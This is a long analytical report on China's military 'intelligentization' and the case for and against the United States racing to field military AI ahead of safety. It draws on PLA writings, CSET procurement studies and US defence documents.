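# Whether China could use AI to overtake US military power, and whether the United States should put speed before safety

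## Where the idea of leapfrogging came from, and how it became an argument about safety

Since about 2017, Chinese officers and officials have described artificial intelligence (AI) as a chance to overtake the US military without first matching it ship for ship and aircraft for aircraft. American officials took the idea seriously and repeated it as a warning. Some people in Washington then concluded that the United States should get AI into its own forces as fast as it can, and deal later with systems that misfire, fail under attack or slip out of their operators' control. This view can be called "catch-up first, safety later", though the phrase is not a quotation from any official. Opponents answer that work on safety is part of winning, because a weapon that its own side cannot rely on adds little combat power.

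### Three stages of modernization

The People's Liberation Army (PLA), the armed forces of the Chinese Communist Party, divides its modernization into three stages. Mechanization equips the force with trucks, tanks, warships and aircraft. Informatization connects them. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024) describes it as the use of information technology to improve command, aid precision strikes and exploit space, computer networks and the electromagnetic spectrum. Intelligentization, the newest stage, builds AI and related technologies into the force.

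To find an enemy ship, for example, a mechanized force sends an aircraft. An informatized force gets the ship's position from a satellite and passes it over a data link to a missile battery. In an intelligentized force, software searches the satellite images, identifies the ship and recommends which battery should fire. Some of this work had begun by 2019, when the analyst Elsa Kania reported in an essay for the Hoover Institution that a Chinese fund for naval innovation had paid for software that detects ships in satellite imagery.

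The stages overlap. In his speech to the Communist Party's congress in October 2017, Xi Jinping, China's leader, told the PLA to complete basic mechanization and make progress on informatization by 2020, and also to speed up intelligentization. China's 14th Five-Year Plan later directed the military to develop all three together. But the PLA has published no official concept of intelligentized warfare, and Bresnick considers the vagueness deliberate. One scholar at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology used the word broadly, to cover people, equipment and ways of fighting. Outsiders therefore have no agreed standard for judging whether the PLA has succeeded or failed.

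Leapfrogging means overtaking a stronger rival by moving straight to a new generation of technology. Róbert Vass, the founder of the think tank Globsec, told Army Technology that China will never equal the United States in traditional forces, but that new technologies could make those forces obsolete. For China to overtake the United States this way, the older equipment has to lose much of its value, and China has to adopt the replacement faster. Carrier aviation shows why a latecomer might adopt new technology faster. The PLA has little experience of flying crewed aircraft from carriers, so it has less to unlearn. After a Chinese company showed a stealth drone at the Zhuhai air show in 2018, observers speculated that China's navy might be the first to fly uncrewed aircraft from a carrier. American naval advisers on the committee known as NRAC worried about a cruder route, in which an adversary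 would "leapfrog our autonomous capability" by buying the small US companies that were developing it.

### From the Third Offset to overtaking on the curve

The Chinese idea of leapfrogging grew partly out of an idea in US defence planning, the "offset", which is a technological advantage that cancels out a rival's strengths. Nuclear weapons were the first offset. The second combined stealth aircraft, precision strike and battle networks, which link sensors to weapons. By the mid-2010s China and Russia had built good battle networks of their own, along with weapons meant to keep American ships and aircraft at a distance. The Pentagon answered with a Third Offset Strategy based on learning systems, closer teamwork between people and machines, and networked autonomous weapons. PLA strategists followed the strategy from the start, and Kania argues in the Hoover Institution essay that it intensified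 China's own push into the same technologies.

Google's AlphaGo program strengthened the push in the spring of 2016 by defeating Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. In a commentary calling for AI in joint command, officers of the PLA's Joint Staff Department cited the match as evidence of what such software could do for operational planning and war games.

In July 2017 China's State Council, the national cabinet, issued the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. Its scope is broader than military leapfrogging, though Western writers often cite it as the charter for that idea. In DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), the term "leapfrog development" is applied to national competitiveness and to technical fields such as swarm intelligence, in which many simple machines coordinate. The plan aims to make China the world's primary centre of AI innovation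 by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan. National defence is one of several fields of application, although the plan calls for technology to be transferred in both directions between civilian and military users. The State Council also conceded that China lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips, and asked for AI development that would be "safe, reliable, and controllable".

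The phrase became more definite as others repeated it. An August 2020 story from Medill, Northwestern University's journalism school, quoted the plan as calling AI a "historic opportunity [for] leapfrog development". In the translation, those two phrases are far apart in a long sentence about economic and social development as well as security.

Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi gave a military version of the idea. He directed the Science and Technology Commission of the Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA, and he called intelligentization a "rare opportunity" to "overtake [competitors] on the curve", in the wording Bresnick gives. The image comes from motor racing, in which a driver who cannot pass a faster car on the straight may pass it on a bend, where both have to slow down. Liu also spoke of a strategic opportunity for "innovation leapfrogging", which China could still miss.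 Seven years later, Chai and Hsieh (2024), two researchers at a Taiwanese defence institute, still called it a "window of opportunity" in *The Development and Challenges of China’s Military Intelligentization*, but judged that China could not reverse its lag behind the United States in military AI in the short term.

Mark Esper, then US Secretary of Defense, brought the idea into American politics on 5 November 2019, in *Remarks by Secretary Esper at National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence*. Congress had set up the commission (NSCAI) as an advisory body the year before. Esper said that whichever nation harnessed AI first would have a decisive advantage for many years, and added, "We have to get there first." Later in the speech, he said the United States faced a "mighty task" in converting the world's most advanced military to AI, whereas China believed it could "leapfrog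 our current technology and go straight to the next generation". His example was long-range uncrewed submarines, which Beijing thought were a cheap counter to American naval power.

Esper promised to develop AI lawfully and ethically, and said the country had to get the new ethical principles for military AI right. He did not ask anyone to postpone safety. He said late budgets from Congress and a purchasing culture too averse to risk were slowing the Pentagon down.

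### What safety means for a weapon

In this report, a military AI system is safe if it does what its commanders intend, keeps working under attack and in unfamiliar conditions, and lets people monitor and stop it.

A system is reliable if it does its job correctly, at a known rate, in the conditions it was built for. Esper imagined a tank whose software scans the horizon and tells a civilian truck from an enemy vehicle within milliseconds, leaving the crew to decide whether to fire. That software is reliable if it tells them apart as accurately on its hundredth day in the field as it did in trials.

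Robustness means maintaining that performance when conditions change or an enemy interferes. Larry Lewis (2019), in *AI Safety*, a study for the US Navy, points to experiments in which a few altered pixels, or a patch placed on an image, made vision software mistake one object for another. An enemy who learned to put the right patch on a truck could fool the tank's software without changing its code. NSCAI's *Chapter 7*, part of its 2021 final report, also warns that AI systems tend to be brittle at the edges of their competence and that those edges are hard to predict.

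Steerability means that the system follows its commander's purpose and limits, including limits that change. Lewis asks what happens if software produces an unexpected result and an aircraft crosses a contested border. The route may be excellent by the software's own measure, but it breaks a limit the commander took for granted, and the government on the other side may treat it as an attack. *Weapons Systems Safety when Deploying AI Technology* (2021), a Naval Postgraduate School project, adds that doctrine, procedures and constraints change, and that AI trained under the old ones may not adapt.

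Controllability means that people can watch the system, intervene and call it off. If jamming cuts the link to an armed drone, its operator can no longer cancel an attack, however well the drone recognizes targets. Lewis proposes deciding in advance what the machine does when the link fails, such as flying back to a set location.

A weapon can be safe in this narrow sense without being ethical or legal. A drone that destroys exactly the building its commander chose has worked safely, even if the building is a hospital and the strike is a crime. A weapon can also pass every legal review and then mistake a friendly jet for a missile. The law of armed conflict requires attacks to be militarily necessary, to distinguish fighters from civilians and to keep civilian harm in proportion. Ethical debate covers further questions, such as whether a machine should ever choose to kill. Lewis complained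 that safety had become "the forgotten stepchild of ethics" at the Pentagon, which was looking for ethicists when many of its problems needed engineers and people with operational experience.

Safety and ethics partly overlap. A commander whose software confuses trucks with tanks will struggle to obey the law, and Lewis counts civilian deaths among safety failures, along with the killing of friendly troops and accidental escalation. But a government could adopt "safety later" without "ethics later", or the reverse. Civilian writers use "safety" differently again. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, for example, uses "AI safety" to refer to long-term fears about hostile superintelligence.

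### The argument for putting safety second

The military argument seems to have first appeared in print in a study by Lewis, who opposed it. Lewis attributed it only to what "some may say" and rebutted it. The study is dated September 2019, and its publisher, CNA (2019), a research organization that works for the Navy, says it was released publicly on 22 October, two weeks before Esper spoke. Kania had warned earlier that year that rivalry might lead both countries to compromise on safety. NSCAI replied in 2021.

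Advocates of speed became more vocal afterwards, often in a civilian setting. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the campaign through an essay by the investor Marc Andreessen against AI safety regulation and an open letter from Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, urging President Trump to win "the AI war". A critic in Responsible Statecraft summarized such campaigners' message as "build AI first and worry about the potential consequences later". The closest official equivalent is the January 2026 AI strategy of the Department of War (the name the Department of Defense has used for itself since September 2025).

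Set out in full, the argument has five premises.

1. AI can decide wars. Esper's "decisive advantage" is this premise in its strong form. The evidence to check it against is what AI has done for the armies that have already fought with it.
2. China could use AI to overtake the United States. That depends on what the PLA has fielded, what holds it back, and which country is ahead in 2026.
3. Safety work costs time. It certainly takes some. But if budgets, procurement or old computer systems are what delay American weapons, then cutting tests and rules will win back very little.
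4. Lost time costs more than failures do. Here the record of recent wars matters again, this time for what unreliable systems have cost the side using them, and what slowness has cost.
5. Safety can be added later. Engineers would have to be able to repair systems already in service, and soldiers who had watched a system fail would have to come back to trusting it. Experiments on how people use military AI bear on the second condition. The first belongs to the wider dispute over whether safety is part of combat power or an extra.

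The first two premises give only a reason to hurry. Someone who accepts both could conclude that the Pentagon should spend more, buy faster and test faster. NSCAI took roughly that position. Its *Final Report Executive Summary* says the United States "must act now to field AI systems", but also insists on fielding them with "justified confidence". The argument for postponing safety depends on the other three premises, because fielding first is better only if the harm from arriving late exceeds the harm from failures in the meantime plus the cost of fixing systems already in use.

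A shorter version of the argument, without the comparison, is that the United States need not care about AI safety because China does not. Brian Tse, in *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S*, calls this flawed logic that excuses a reckless race. The 2017 plan's request for controllable AI also counts against the claim that China does not care, though a request in a planning document is weak evidence of what a military does.

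All these versions also assume that China's pace does not depend on America's. If American speed makes China faster, the United States loses part of the time it gained by postponing safety. Critics writing in Lawfare think this is likely, because rivals quickly copy and reverse-engineer advances in AI, so racing ahead often speeds up the competitor. The Third Offset also casts doubt on the assumption, because the Pentagon adopted it to regain a lead over China and Russia, and PLA planners took it as a reason to move faster.

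## The case that China could overtake the United States through AI

China would not need the stronger military everywhere to overtake the United States in the region that matters most to Beijing. The Department of War's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People’s Republic of China 2025* (2025) reports that the PLA's current focus is the First Island Chain, which runs from Japan to the Malay Peninsula, and that China expects to be able to win a war over Taiwan by the end of 2027. American reinforcements would have to cross an ocean to reach that war and would then depend on a small number of carriers, bases and satellites. The strongest case that China could overtake the United States through AI is that AI could help it defeat this force while its own military remained weaker overall.

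### The latecomer's advantage

Besides having less to unlearn, a latecomer has fewer officers whose careers were built on older weapons. In an established military, those officers help decide what to buy next. A navy run by former carrier captains will tend to see drones as support for carriers, whereas a latecomer can give drones the main role.

Carrier drones are the clearest test of this so far. Liu's *How China's GJ-11 'Sharp Sword' UAV is poised for crucial roles* describes the GJ-11 as possibly the world's first and only operational ship-based stealth combat drone. The PLA also seems willing to reorganize itself radically. Its Strategic Support Force had been the core of its information warfare effort since 2016, but Beijing dissolved it after eight years and put its parts directly under the Central Military Commission.

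But the advantage is shrinking. China's navy aims to have nine aircraft carriers by 2035, so it will soon have captains whose careers depend on carriers. The PLA has also been slow to change its doctrine. The Department of War notes that it issued one generation of doctrine in 1999 and did not start the next until 2020.

### Attacking the system behind the weapons

A weaker force gains more from AI if it can avoid fighting the stronger one ship against ship. PLA theorists have worked on how to do this for more than two decades. *Systems Confrontation and System Destruction Warfare* (Engstrom 2018), a RAND study of Chinese military writing, found that the theorists see modern war as a contest between "operational systems". An operational system is everything a force needs for a campaign, joined by information networks. It includes command, firepower, reconnaissance, information warfare and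 support.

System destruction warfare is the PLA's theory of how to win such a contest. The attacker tries to stop the parts of the enemy's system from working together. An enemy in that condition "loses the will and ability to resist", according to a Chinese text that Engstrom quotes. This could happen while most of the enemy's ships are still afloat.

Engstrom found four kinds of target in the Chinese literature, and a US carrier group contains all of them. The PLA could interrupt the flow of information by jamming the links that carry radar data from aircraft to ships. It could destroy a command post or a radar, which Chinese writers count among the system's essential factors. It could attack the structure of a whole network, for example by disabling satellites that every ship relies on. Or it could disrupt the timing, so that warnings reach the ships after the missiles do. TRADOC's *Emulating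 China's Systems Confrontation Warfare Concept for U.S. Army Training* (2025) lists the order in which American soldiers should expect attacks: command systems, then high-tech weapons, then support, and finally morale.

Multi-domain precision warfare, which PLA writers began to discuss in 2021, gives AI a central role in this kind of fighting. It is about finding the enemy's weak point and hitting it before the enemy can repair or move it, whereas system destruction warfare is mainly about what to break. A single network would gather data from sensors on land, at sea, in the air and in space. Software would search the data for weaknesses in the American system, and a central command would send the missile, jammer or cyberattack that could reach them soonest. The Department of War calls multi-domain precision warfare the PLA's core operational concept.

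The theory suits a latecomer because American forces draw strength from their networks, and the more a force depends on its networks, the more it loses when they fail. The Department of War thinks Beijing probably believes that cyberattacks work even better against militarily superior opponents who rely on information technology. However, the PLA needs networks too. Wuthnow, in slides for the US National Defense University, states the theory's assumption that China's own system will keep working while the enemy's collapses. Engstrom also warned in 2018 that many of the capabilities described in the Chinese texts were aspirations.

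### What the PLA has tried to buy

Procurement notices offer the most detailed public evidence of how far the PLA is acting on these ideas. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) studied more than 9,000 requests for proposals that the PLA published between January 2023 and December 2024.

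The researchers used keyword searches and OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini language model to select AI-related documents from a larger set of procurement documents. They included documents that might involve AI or autonomous systems, hardware for them, or the collection and labelling of data, but excluded medical systems. GPT-4.1-mini also translated the documents into English. The researchers then read a large subset themselves, checking the translations against the Chinese text. They concentrated on command, communications, cyber operations, surveillance and targeting, and left most requests for robots, vehicles, chips and satellites to later papers. The figure of 9,000 is therefore broad, covering smart manufacturing and data management as well as software for finding targets.

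Many of the PLA's requests gave contractors only three to six months to deliver. Most of the budgets were small, and Probasco and colleagues infer that the PLA was often buying prototypes and did not expect much from any single one. Buying many inexpensive prototypes is a sensible way to learn about a new technology, because the buyer can drop the bad ones early. It does not show that the PLA skips testing before it gives a weapon to its troops. The PLA also limited its own experimentation by often requiring bidders to have been in business for at least three years, which shuts out many start-ups. It made exceptions, since some requests asked for models from DeepSeek, which was founded in 2023.

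The researchers had no access to classified documents and found no request for a major weapons system. They could not tell which requests had led to a working product, or how well any product performed. They also did not count requests by task or technique, because many documents were vague or covered several tasks. The study is therefore good evidence of what the PLA wants and how widely it is experimenting, but weak evidence of what it can already do.

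### Finding submarines, ships and satellites

American submarines tend to be harder to detect than Chinese ones, and they could do great damage to a fleet crossing to Taiwan. Much of their protection comes from the sea. Sound bends as it passes between layers of water that differ in temperature and saltiness, so a submarine can hide from a sonar on the other side of a layer. Noise from waves, marine animals and merchant ships can also mask the submarine's own faint sound.

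The PLA wants to use AI on both problems. Probasco and colleagues found requests to map salinity, predict underwater temperatures and record the ocean's normal background noise. With a good enough record of normal conditions, software could flag unusual sounds. Other requests asked for AI that recognizes submarines in sonar data, builds three-dimensional images of small underwater objects or improves the homing of torpedoes. In a Foreign Affairs essay reposted by QOSHE as *China’s AI Arsenal* (2026), CSET researchers wrote that Beijing has already placed advanced sensors in the oceans and in space to monitor undersea activity, but they described tracking American submarines around the globe as an eventual goal. Ocean maps are also useful for fishing and weather forecasting, and a request for one does not prove that the PLA can follow a quiet submarine across open water.

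Surface ships are easier to see, and China already has many of the sensors. The Department of War counted more than 500 Chinese satellites capable of surveillance and reconnaissance by the end of 2024, and China launched 67 that year. It also has over-the-horizon radars, which bounce signals off the upper atmosphere to reach past the curve of the Earth. These can probably detect ships and aircraft between the first and second island chains. The sensors collect more than China has people to examine. Software can examine every image of a stretch of ocean, and the PLA has asked for programs that learn the usual patterns of shipping from the position signals most vessels broadcast. A large ship that appeared on radar but sent no signal would then stand out.

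American forces also rely on satellites for communications and intelligence. The PLA asked for algorithms that calculate a satellite's orbit, detect changes in it and predict what equipment the satellite carries. China already has ground-based jammers and lasers that could use this information. But the evidence that AI is involved is weaker here than at sea. The space requests were short, and Probasco and colleagues caution that "algorithm" may refer to ordinary orbital mechanics and that the Chinese word for "target" may mean only an object to detect.

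### How a strike on a carrier group would have to work

Suppose an American carrier group is sailing towards Taiwan, 1,000 nautical miles from the Chinese coast. The Department of War estimates that Chinese strikes would probably be effective out to 1,500 to 2,000 nautical miles, so the ships would probably be within range. To hit them, the PLA would still have to complete a kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to striking it and checking the result. The US military divides this sequence into six steps.

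| Step | What AI could add | What could break it |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Software searches satellite images and radar data for large ships | Cloud, jamming or a gap in satellite coverage |
| Fix | Software combines several sensors to tell the carrier from a tanker and locate it | Decoys, or two sensors reporting different ships as one |
| Track | Software predicts the ship's course and picks it up again on the next sensor | The ship turns while no sensor can see it |
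| Choose a weapon and a time | Software proposes options to a commander | The commander rejects a good option or accepts a bad one |
| Engage | Software updates the position and helps the missile pick out the ship | Lost communications, decoys or missile defences |
| Assess | Software compares images from before and after the strike | Smoke, or no sensor in place to look |

AI would help most by shortening the delay between detecting the ship and hitting it. A carrier can sail about 30 nautical miles in an hour. If an hour passes between the last accurate sighting and the missile's arrival, the ship could be anywhere in a circle with a radius of 30 nautical miles, which covers about 2,800 square nautical miles. If only 20 minutes pass, the radius is 10 nautical miles and the area is about 310 square nautical miles, a ninth as large. The missile's own sensor has a far better chance of finding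 the ship in the smaller circle.

Speed does not help if one of the six steps fails, and the whole chain can be unreliable even when each step usually works. In a hypothetical case where each step works 90% of the time and failures are independent, the whole chain works about 53% of the time (0.9⁶). If each step works 80% of the time, the figure drops to 26%.

Backups improve the odds. If two independent sensors each have an 80% chance of seeing the ship, the chance that at least one sees it is 96%, which is one reason to want hundreds of satellites. But in war, failures are seldom independent. Jamming that cuts the PLA's communications could disrupt the tracking, the commander's decision and the missile's updates at the same time. A flaw in software used in several steps could do the same, so China needs reliable AI for this plan as much as the United States does for its own.

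Most of the PLA's targeting requests in the CSET study concerned finding, fixing and tracking targets, and a few concerned damage assessment. That fits a force that already has long-range missiles and needs to know where to send them. It also suggests that the United States would respond by interfering with Chinese targeting. Probasco and colleagues recommend that Washington invest in deception and in ways to defeat Chinese sensors, since a carrier group survives if it disrupts any step in the targeting process before the missile arrives.

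### Software for inexperienced commanders

The PLA has not fought a war in decades, and Chinese leaders doubt the judgement of many of its officers. PLA writers call these officers' failings the "five incapables". Decision support software could give them some of the help a good staff provides, by gathering reports, showing where forces are, comparing possible plans and estimating how the enemy will respond. If it worked, it would probably help a mediocre commander more than an excellent one, so the PLA might gain more from it than the US military would.

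The PLA requests in the CSET study cover both political and battlefield decisions. Some were for systems that collect news and social media posts and predict unrest or international tension. One was for automatic matching of intelligence from several sources to a target's location. The most ambitious request for controlling forces was for a system that could direct more than 80 airborne assets at once over distances of more than 200 miles. No officer could steer 80 aircraft individually, so the software would have to divide up the tasks and plan the routes, leaving the officer with a few choices about the whole group. The request is not evidence that anyone has delivered such a system.

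War games offer a partial substitute for combat experience. The PLA trains against "blue forces" that copy the equipment, organization and tactics of the US military, and the Department of War says the PLA is almost certainly adding more AI to its war games. A commander could fight the same simulated battle many times and see how different plans turn out. But the simulated US forces would have to behave like the real ones for the commander to learn what works against them.

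An inexperienced officer will also struggle to notice when the software is wrong, which weakens this part of the case. The CSET researchers raise this problem in the QOSHE essay. They worry that the PLA may use decision support in place of good officers, and that its commanders could then misread military or diplomatic signals in a crisis.

### Large numbers of cheap machines

The United States has spent heavily on ships and aircraft that are excellent, expensive and slow to replace. An opponent with many cheap drones can accept losses that the United States cannot, and can make it use up costly interceptors on targets of little value. Without AI, how many drones an opponent can fly depends on how many trained operators and working radio links it has. If the drones can navigate and coordinate by themselves, one person can direct many, and some can continue their mission after the enemy jams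 the link.

According to the QOSHE essay, the PLA is requesting large quantities of small, cheap drones and developing swarms that can identify, track and attack a target together. The Pentagon has pursued a similar idea through its Replicator programme. CSET's *Machines in the Alleyways*, a notice about an article in The Diplomat, describes PLA-linked research on lethal autonomous swarms for fighting in cities, particularly in a war over Taiwan.

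China displayed some of its larger uncrewed systems at the Victory Day parade in Beijing on 3 September 2025. Janes, a defence publisher, counted seven new types of uncrewed aircraft. Chen's *China Unveils New UCAV, CCA Designs In Victory Day Parade* identified two new uncrewed combat aircraft and two new "collaborative combat aircraft", which fly alongside crewed jets. The parade also included uncrewed ground vehicles and the AJX002, a very large underwater drone. Janes suggested that drones of this kind could watch important sea lanes or threaten valuable ships without putting a crew at risk.

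The J-20S, a two-seat stealth fighter, led a formation. Aita (2025), in *The Rapid Evolution of China’s Air Power*, a commentary for Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, explains that AI is supposed to help the person in its back seat process information and control several drones in real time. The drones would fly ahead into the most dangerous airspace while the fighter stayed far behind.

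Aita was most struck by a new stealth drone that resembles the American YFQ-42, a collaborative combat aircraft that had first flown only a week before the parade. A Chinese general had said beforehand that all the equipment on display would be in active service. Assuming this was true, Aita judged that the drone was probably already entering mass production. Many Western analysts had not expected the FH-97, an earlier drone in the same series, to be deployed at scale before 2029. Aita thinks the United States is refining quality while China puts quantity first, which could favour China early in an air battle.

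The parade is much better evidence about China's aircraft than about its AI. A truck towed the new drone past the cameras, so viewers could not judge how well its software would handle jamming or an unfamiliar target. China's enormous drone industry makes the quantities believable, but the claims of autonomy still rest on official descriptions.

### Civilian firms as military suppliers

China's state-owned defence companies have struggled to develop the technologies that intelligentization requires. Civilian companies and universities have much of the missing expertise, and the policy of military-civil fusion aims to bring them into military work. If the policy succeeds, the PLA can draw on engineers at companies that already compete in fast-moving commercial markets.

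McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion*, collected 2,857 AI-related contract award notices that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They found 1,560 organizations that had won at least one contract, and examined the 338 that had won two or more. Of these, 243 were "nontraditional vendors", meaning companies that do not report state ownership. Two-thirds of these vendors were founded after 2010. The 243 together won 764 contracts, more than either the state-owned companies or the research institutions.

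The PLA seems to be giving nontraditional vendors many small contracts while its established suppliers keep the large ones. Among contracts with a published value, state-owned companies won $242.9 million and nontraditional vendors $100.8 million. The average contract was worth about $747,000 to a state-owned company and $170,000 to a nontraditional vendor. Of the 15 organizations with the most contracts, 11 were state-owned companies or research institutions with defence ties.

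A few newcomers have gone beyond small jobs. iFlytek Digital, which has close ties to the speech-recognition firm iFlytek, won 20 contracts, including one for a translation system and one for decision support. Sichuan Tengden, founded in 2016, sold the PLA Rocket Force a combat drone, the TB-001. McFaul and colleagues describe this as one of the first known cases of a company outside the state sector supplying the PLA with a complete military system.

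These figures come only from public notices, and the notices that state a value add up to only $535.5 million, while China's military spending is several hundred billion dollars a year. The researchers relied on companies' own disclosures about their ownership, and they think many nontraditional vendors almost certainly have hidden or informal ties to the state. They also cannot say whether military-civil fusion caused the pattern, because China's technology sector was growing rapidly anyway.

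Even so, a wider group of suppliers would help the PLA adopt commercial advances sooner. It would also make it harder for Washington to cut off the flow of technology, because most of the nontraditional vendors and research institutions in the study are not under US sanctions. The US military has easier access to the world's leading AI companies, but it does not automatically benefit from them. In early 2026 the US government declared one of them, Anthropic, a supply chain risk, which effectively barred it from government work. Probasco and colleagues warn that America's lead in the most advanced models does not guarantee that its military will deploy AI better than the PLA.

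## The case that China's military is held back

Chinese military writers are much less confident in the PLA's progress with AI than Esper was when he warned about it. In articles written for one another, they complain that the PLA lacks data from real combat, that many officers do not understand the software and that China has no good way to test it. Most still want China to press ahead with military AI.

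Four studies in English cover this literature. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND study by Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026), reviews recent journals and news reports. Bresnick covers an earlier period and concentrates on technical obstacles. *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, by Takagi (2025), a colonel in Japan's Ground Self-Defense Force, covers a year of military theory essays in PLA Daily, the Central Military Commission's newspaper. *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI*, from Lancaster University, goes back to 1988.

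| Study | Material | Period | Method of selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | More than 100 journal articles and news pieces | January 2024 to July 2025 | 16 journals in which PLA researchers often publish, plus keyword searches of the news |
| Bresnick | 130 journal articles, 59 of them examined closely | 2020 to 2022 | Searches pairing AI with words such as "weapon", "deterrence" and "strategic stability" |
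| Takagi | About 370 essays, 132 of them on military AI | 2023 | Every PLA Daily essay on military theory |
| *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* | 140 journal articles | 1988 to 2022 | "Intelligent" and "military" in the title |

CSET researchers argued in an earlier study that official plans are poor evidence of what a military does, and that analysts should also read what its officers and engineers write. The Chinese authors write mainly for other specialists in China, so they have little reason to mislead foreigners, and they may damage their careers by criticizing the PLA in print. Bresnick therefore took a recommendation to develop a technology as a sign that the PLA did not yet have it.

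But only 20 of the 59 papers that Bresnick examined closely came from people at PLA institutions, and even those authors may know nothing of secret programmes. Censorship may have removed the frankest articles. Some authors may also exaggerate the problems, because warning that China is falling behind is a way to ask for money. The literature is good evidence of which problems Chinese specialists take seriously, but it cannot prove that the PLA still has those problems or that its commanders share the specialists' worries.

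### Fear of falling further behind

Most of the writers Bresnick studied thought the United States was ahead in military AI. Researchers at Tsinghua, one of China's best universities, wrote that military AI in China was "still in its infancy" compared with other powers. Bresnick considers this an overstatement.

The Lancaster study supports this. Its 140 articles mention the United States more often than all other countries combined, usually as a model or a measure of China's own progress. They are mostly about catching up, and much less about overtaking. In 2016, Hu Xiaofeng of the PLA's National Defence University wrote that a military that is late with mechanization can buy newer equipment, and one that is late with informatization can close the gap gradually. But he feared that a country that fell behind in intelligentization might never recover, because a war could come before it caught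 up.

All of this predates 2023, so it is weak evidence about who is ahead now. But it suggests that even people who believed in "overtaking on the curve" hoped for it as much as they predicted it.

### Too little data from war

China has not fought a war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979. This matters more for AI than for older weapons, because most modern AI learns from examples. Software meant to recognize an American destroyer through jamming needs many correctly labeled recordings of such ships under jamming.

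Exercises supply some recordings, but Bresnick found Chinese authors worrying that exercises lack the scale and intensity of combat. Software trained on those recordings might work on the exercise range and fail in battle. Even a real war would not solve the problem at once, because confusion and enemy deception make it hard to label what the sensors recorded. If a missile hit a decoy and nobody found out, engineers might later label the decoy as a ship in the software's training data.

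The PLA has also wasted some of the data it does have. According to researchers at the Dalian Naval Academy, the military keeps some records on paper and seldom digitizes them. Other authors complained that the PLA keeps poor track of its data, so units and suppliers do not know what is available.

The shortage of data was still a common complaint in the articles that Wang and colleagues read. It is particularly serious under water, where sensors are limited and few datasets exist, and in complex air combat. PLA researchers propose recording more exercises, measuring things the same way on every system and building models that can learn from fewer examples. They also want to add synthetic, or computer-generated, data. But a simulated American submarine behaves as Chinese engineers think a real one would, and if they are wrong, software trained against it may fail to find real ones.

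American forces have fought far more than the PLA in recent decades, but mostly against insurgents and much weaker states. No country has data from a war between modern navies in the western Pacific, so the PLA's disadvantage in a war over Taiwan is probably smaller than the difference in experience suggests.

### Systems that do not fit together

A strike on a carrier group depends on sensors, communications and software working together. The writers Bresnick cites saw problems with each. The vice chairman of a Chinese sensor industry alliance wrote that China makes many kinds of sensors, but that their quality is well below that of the best foreign ones. Others noted how hard it is to tell warships from civilian ships in crowded waters. Data often stayed on the aircraft or vehicle that had collected it, because sending it to a processing centre in real time was "impossible". Jamming could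 cut the links between drones and their ground stations. Swarms need even better links, because each drone must constantly share data with the others.

Some authors recommended compensating for poor sensors by using many more of them. China has hundreds of surveillance satellites, which fits that advice. But large numbers do less to make systems compatible. The authors complained that developers were building AI weapons, uncrewed boats and data systems without common standards, which one article described as "scattered and chaotic conditions". This is a serious weakness for a military that expects the better-connected force to win.

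More recently, Wang and colleagues found reports from several regions of China of PLA units using AI to manage logistics information, and many accounts of its use in education and simulated training. For faster battlefield decisions and machines that cooperate with one another, they found discussions of concepts but no concrete applications or results. The most ambitious part of intelligentization therefore lacks public evidence of success. This does not prove that the PLA has no working drone swarm, since it has more reason to hide one than to hide a logistics system.

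### The five incapables

Wang and colleagues spell out the "five incapables" of PLA officers, who often struggle to:

1. judge a situation independently;
2. understand what higher authorities intend;
3. make their own operational decisions;
4. deploy forces;
5. manage unexpected situations.

Decision support software may help with some of these problems, but it also places new demands on officers. Liu Kui of the Nanjing Army Command College points out that a model cannot take responsibility for an action. Its users therefore have to ask it suitable questions, know its limits and decide in advance who is responsible for the result. An article in PLA Daily compared new equipment to a violin, whose quality matters less than the player's skill.

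PLA researchers have suggested a standard curriculum on AI and a library of worked cases. One group proposed lending personnel to big civilian construction projects that use AI, to gain practical experience. Others want to fit the software to its users, such as by changing how it presents options according to how uncertain they are. In June 2025 the PLA also turned a college into a full university for its Information Support Force, the branch that runs its networks. The university offers degrees in subjects such as big data and "intelligent vision", but its graduates will need years to reach senior posts.

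Training can teach officers what a model's confidence score means, but it is less likely to get them to overrule the model in front of their superiors. Doing so requires independence, which the PLA says many of its officers lack.

### The purges

Xi has meanwhile removed many of the people who would have to lead the change. On 28 August 2026 China dismissed two generals, Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli, from the Central Military Commission. *China removes 2 top generals from supreme military command body* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that this left Xi and one other active member on a body that once had seven. The party expelled both generals in September. State media said their cases involved "exceptionally large sums of money" (CNA, *China expels generals accused of graft from Communist Party*, 2026). In October the party promoted Zhang Shengmin, the only general left on the commission, to its Politburo.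 He also has a post overseeing discipline within the military (Wu, *China elevates a military general to the Politburo*, 2026).

The gaps extend below the commission. In August the same broadcaster reported, in *What China's new PLA leaders reveal about Xi's unfinished military rebuild* (2026), that newly promoted generals had taken over key commands but that acting or unconfirmed officers seemed to fill many other senior posts. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, estimated that China had probably purged more than 100 senior commanders since 2022. Li (2026) cites this estimate in *China Ousts 4 More Senior Military Commanders In Widening Purges*, an article from the Epoch Times, a newspaper hostile to the Communist Party.

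Purges on this scale could slow the adoption of AI. Commanders have to let their units try new technology and report honestly when it fails, but an acting commander has good reason to avoid a visible failure. Officers who already hesitate to make decisions alone are unlikely to become bolder while investigators arrest their superiors.

The evidence that the purges have caused a delay is thin, though. The PLA published thousands of requests for AI-related products in 2023 and 2024 and paraded its new drones in 2025, all while the purges were under way. Removing corrupt officers may even help if they had been buying bad equipment. The purges are more likely to hurt the PLA in a crisis, when it would need experienced people to question a plan or a machine's recommendation.

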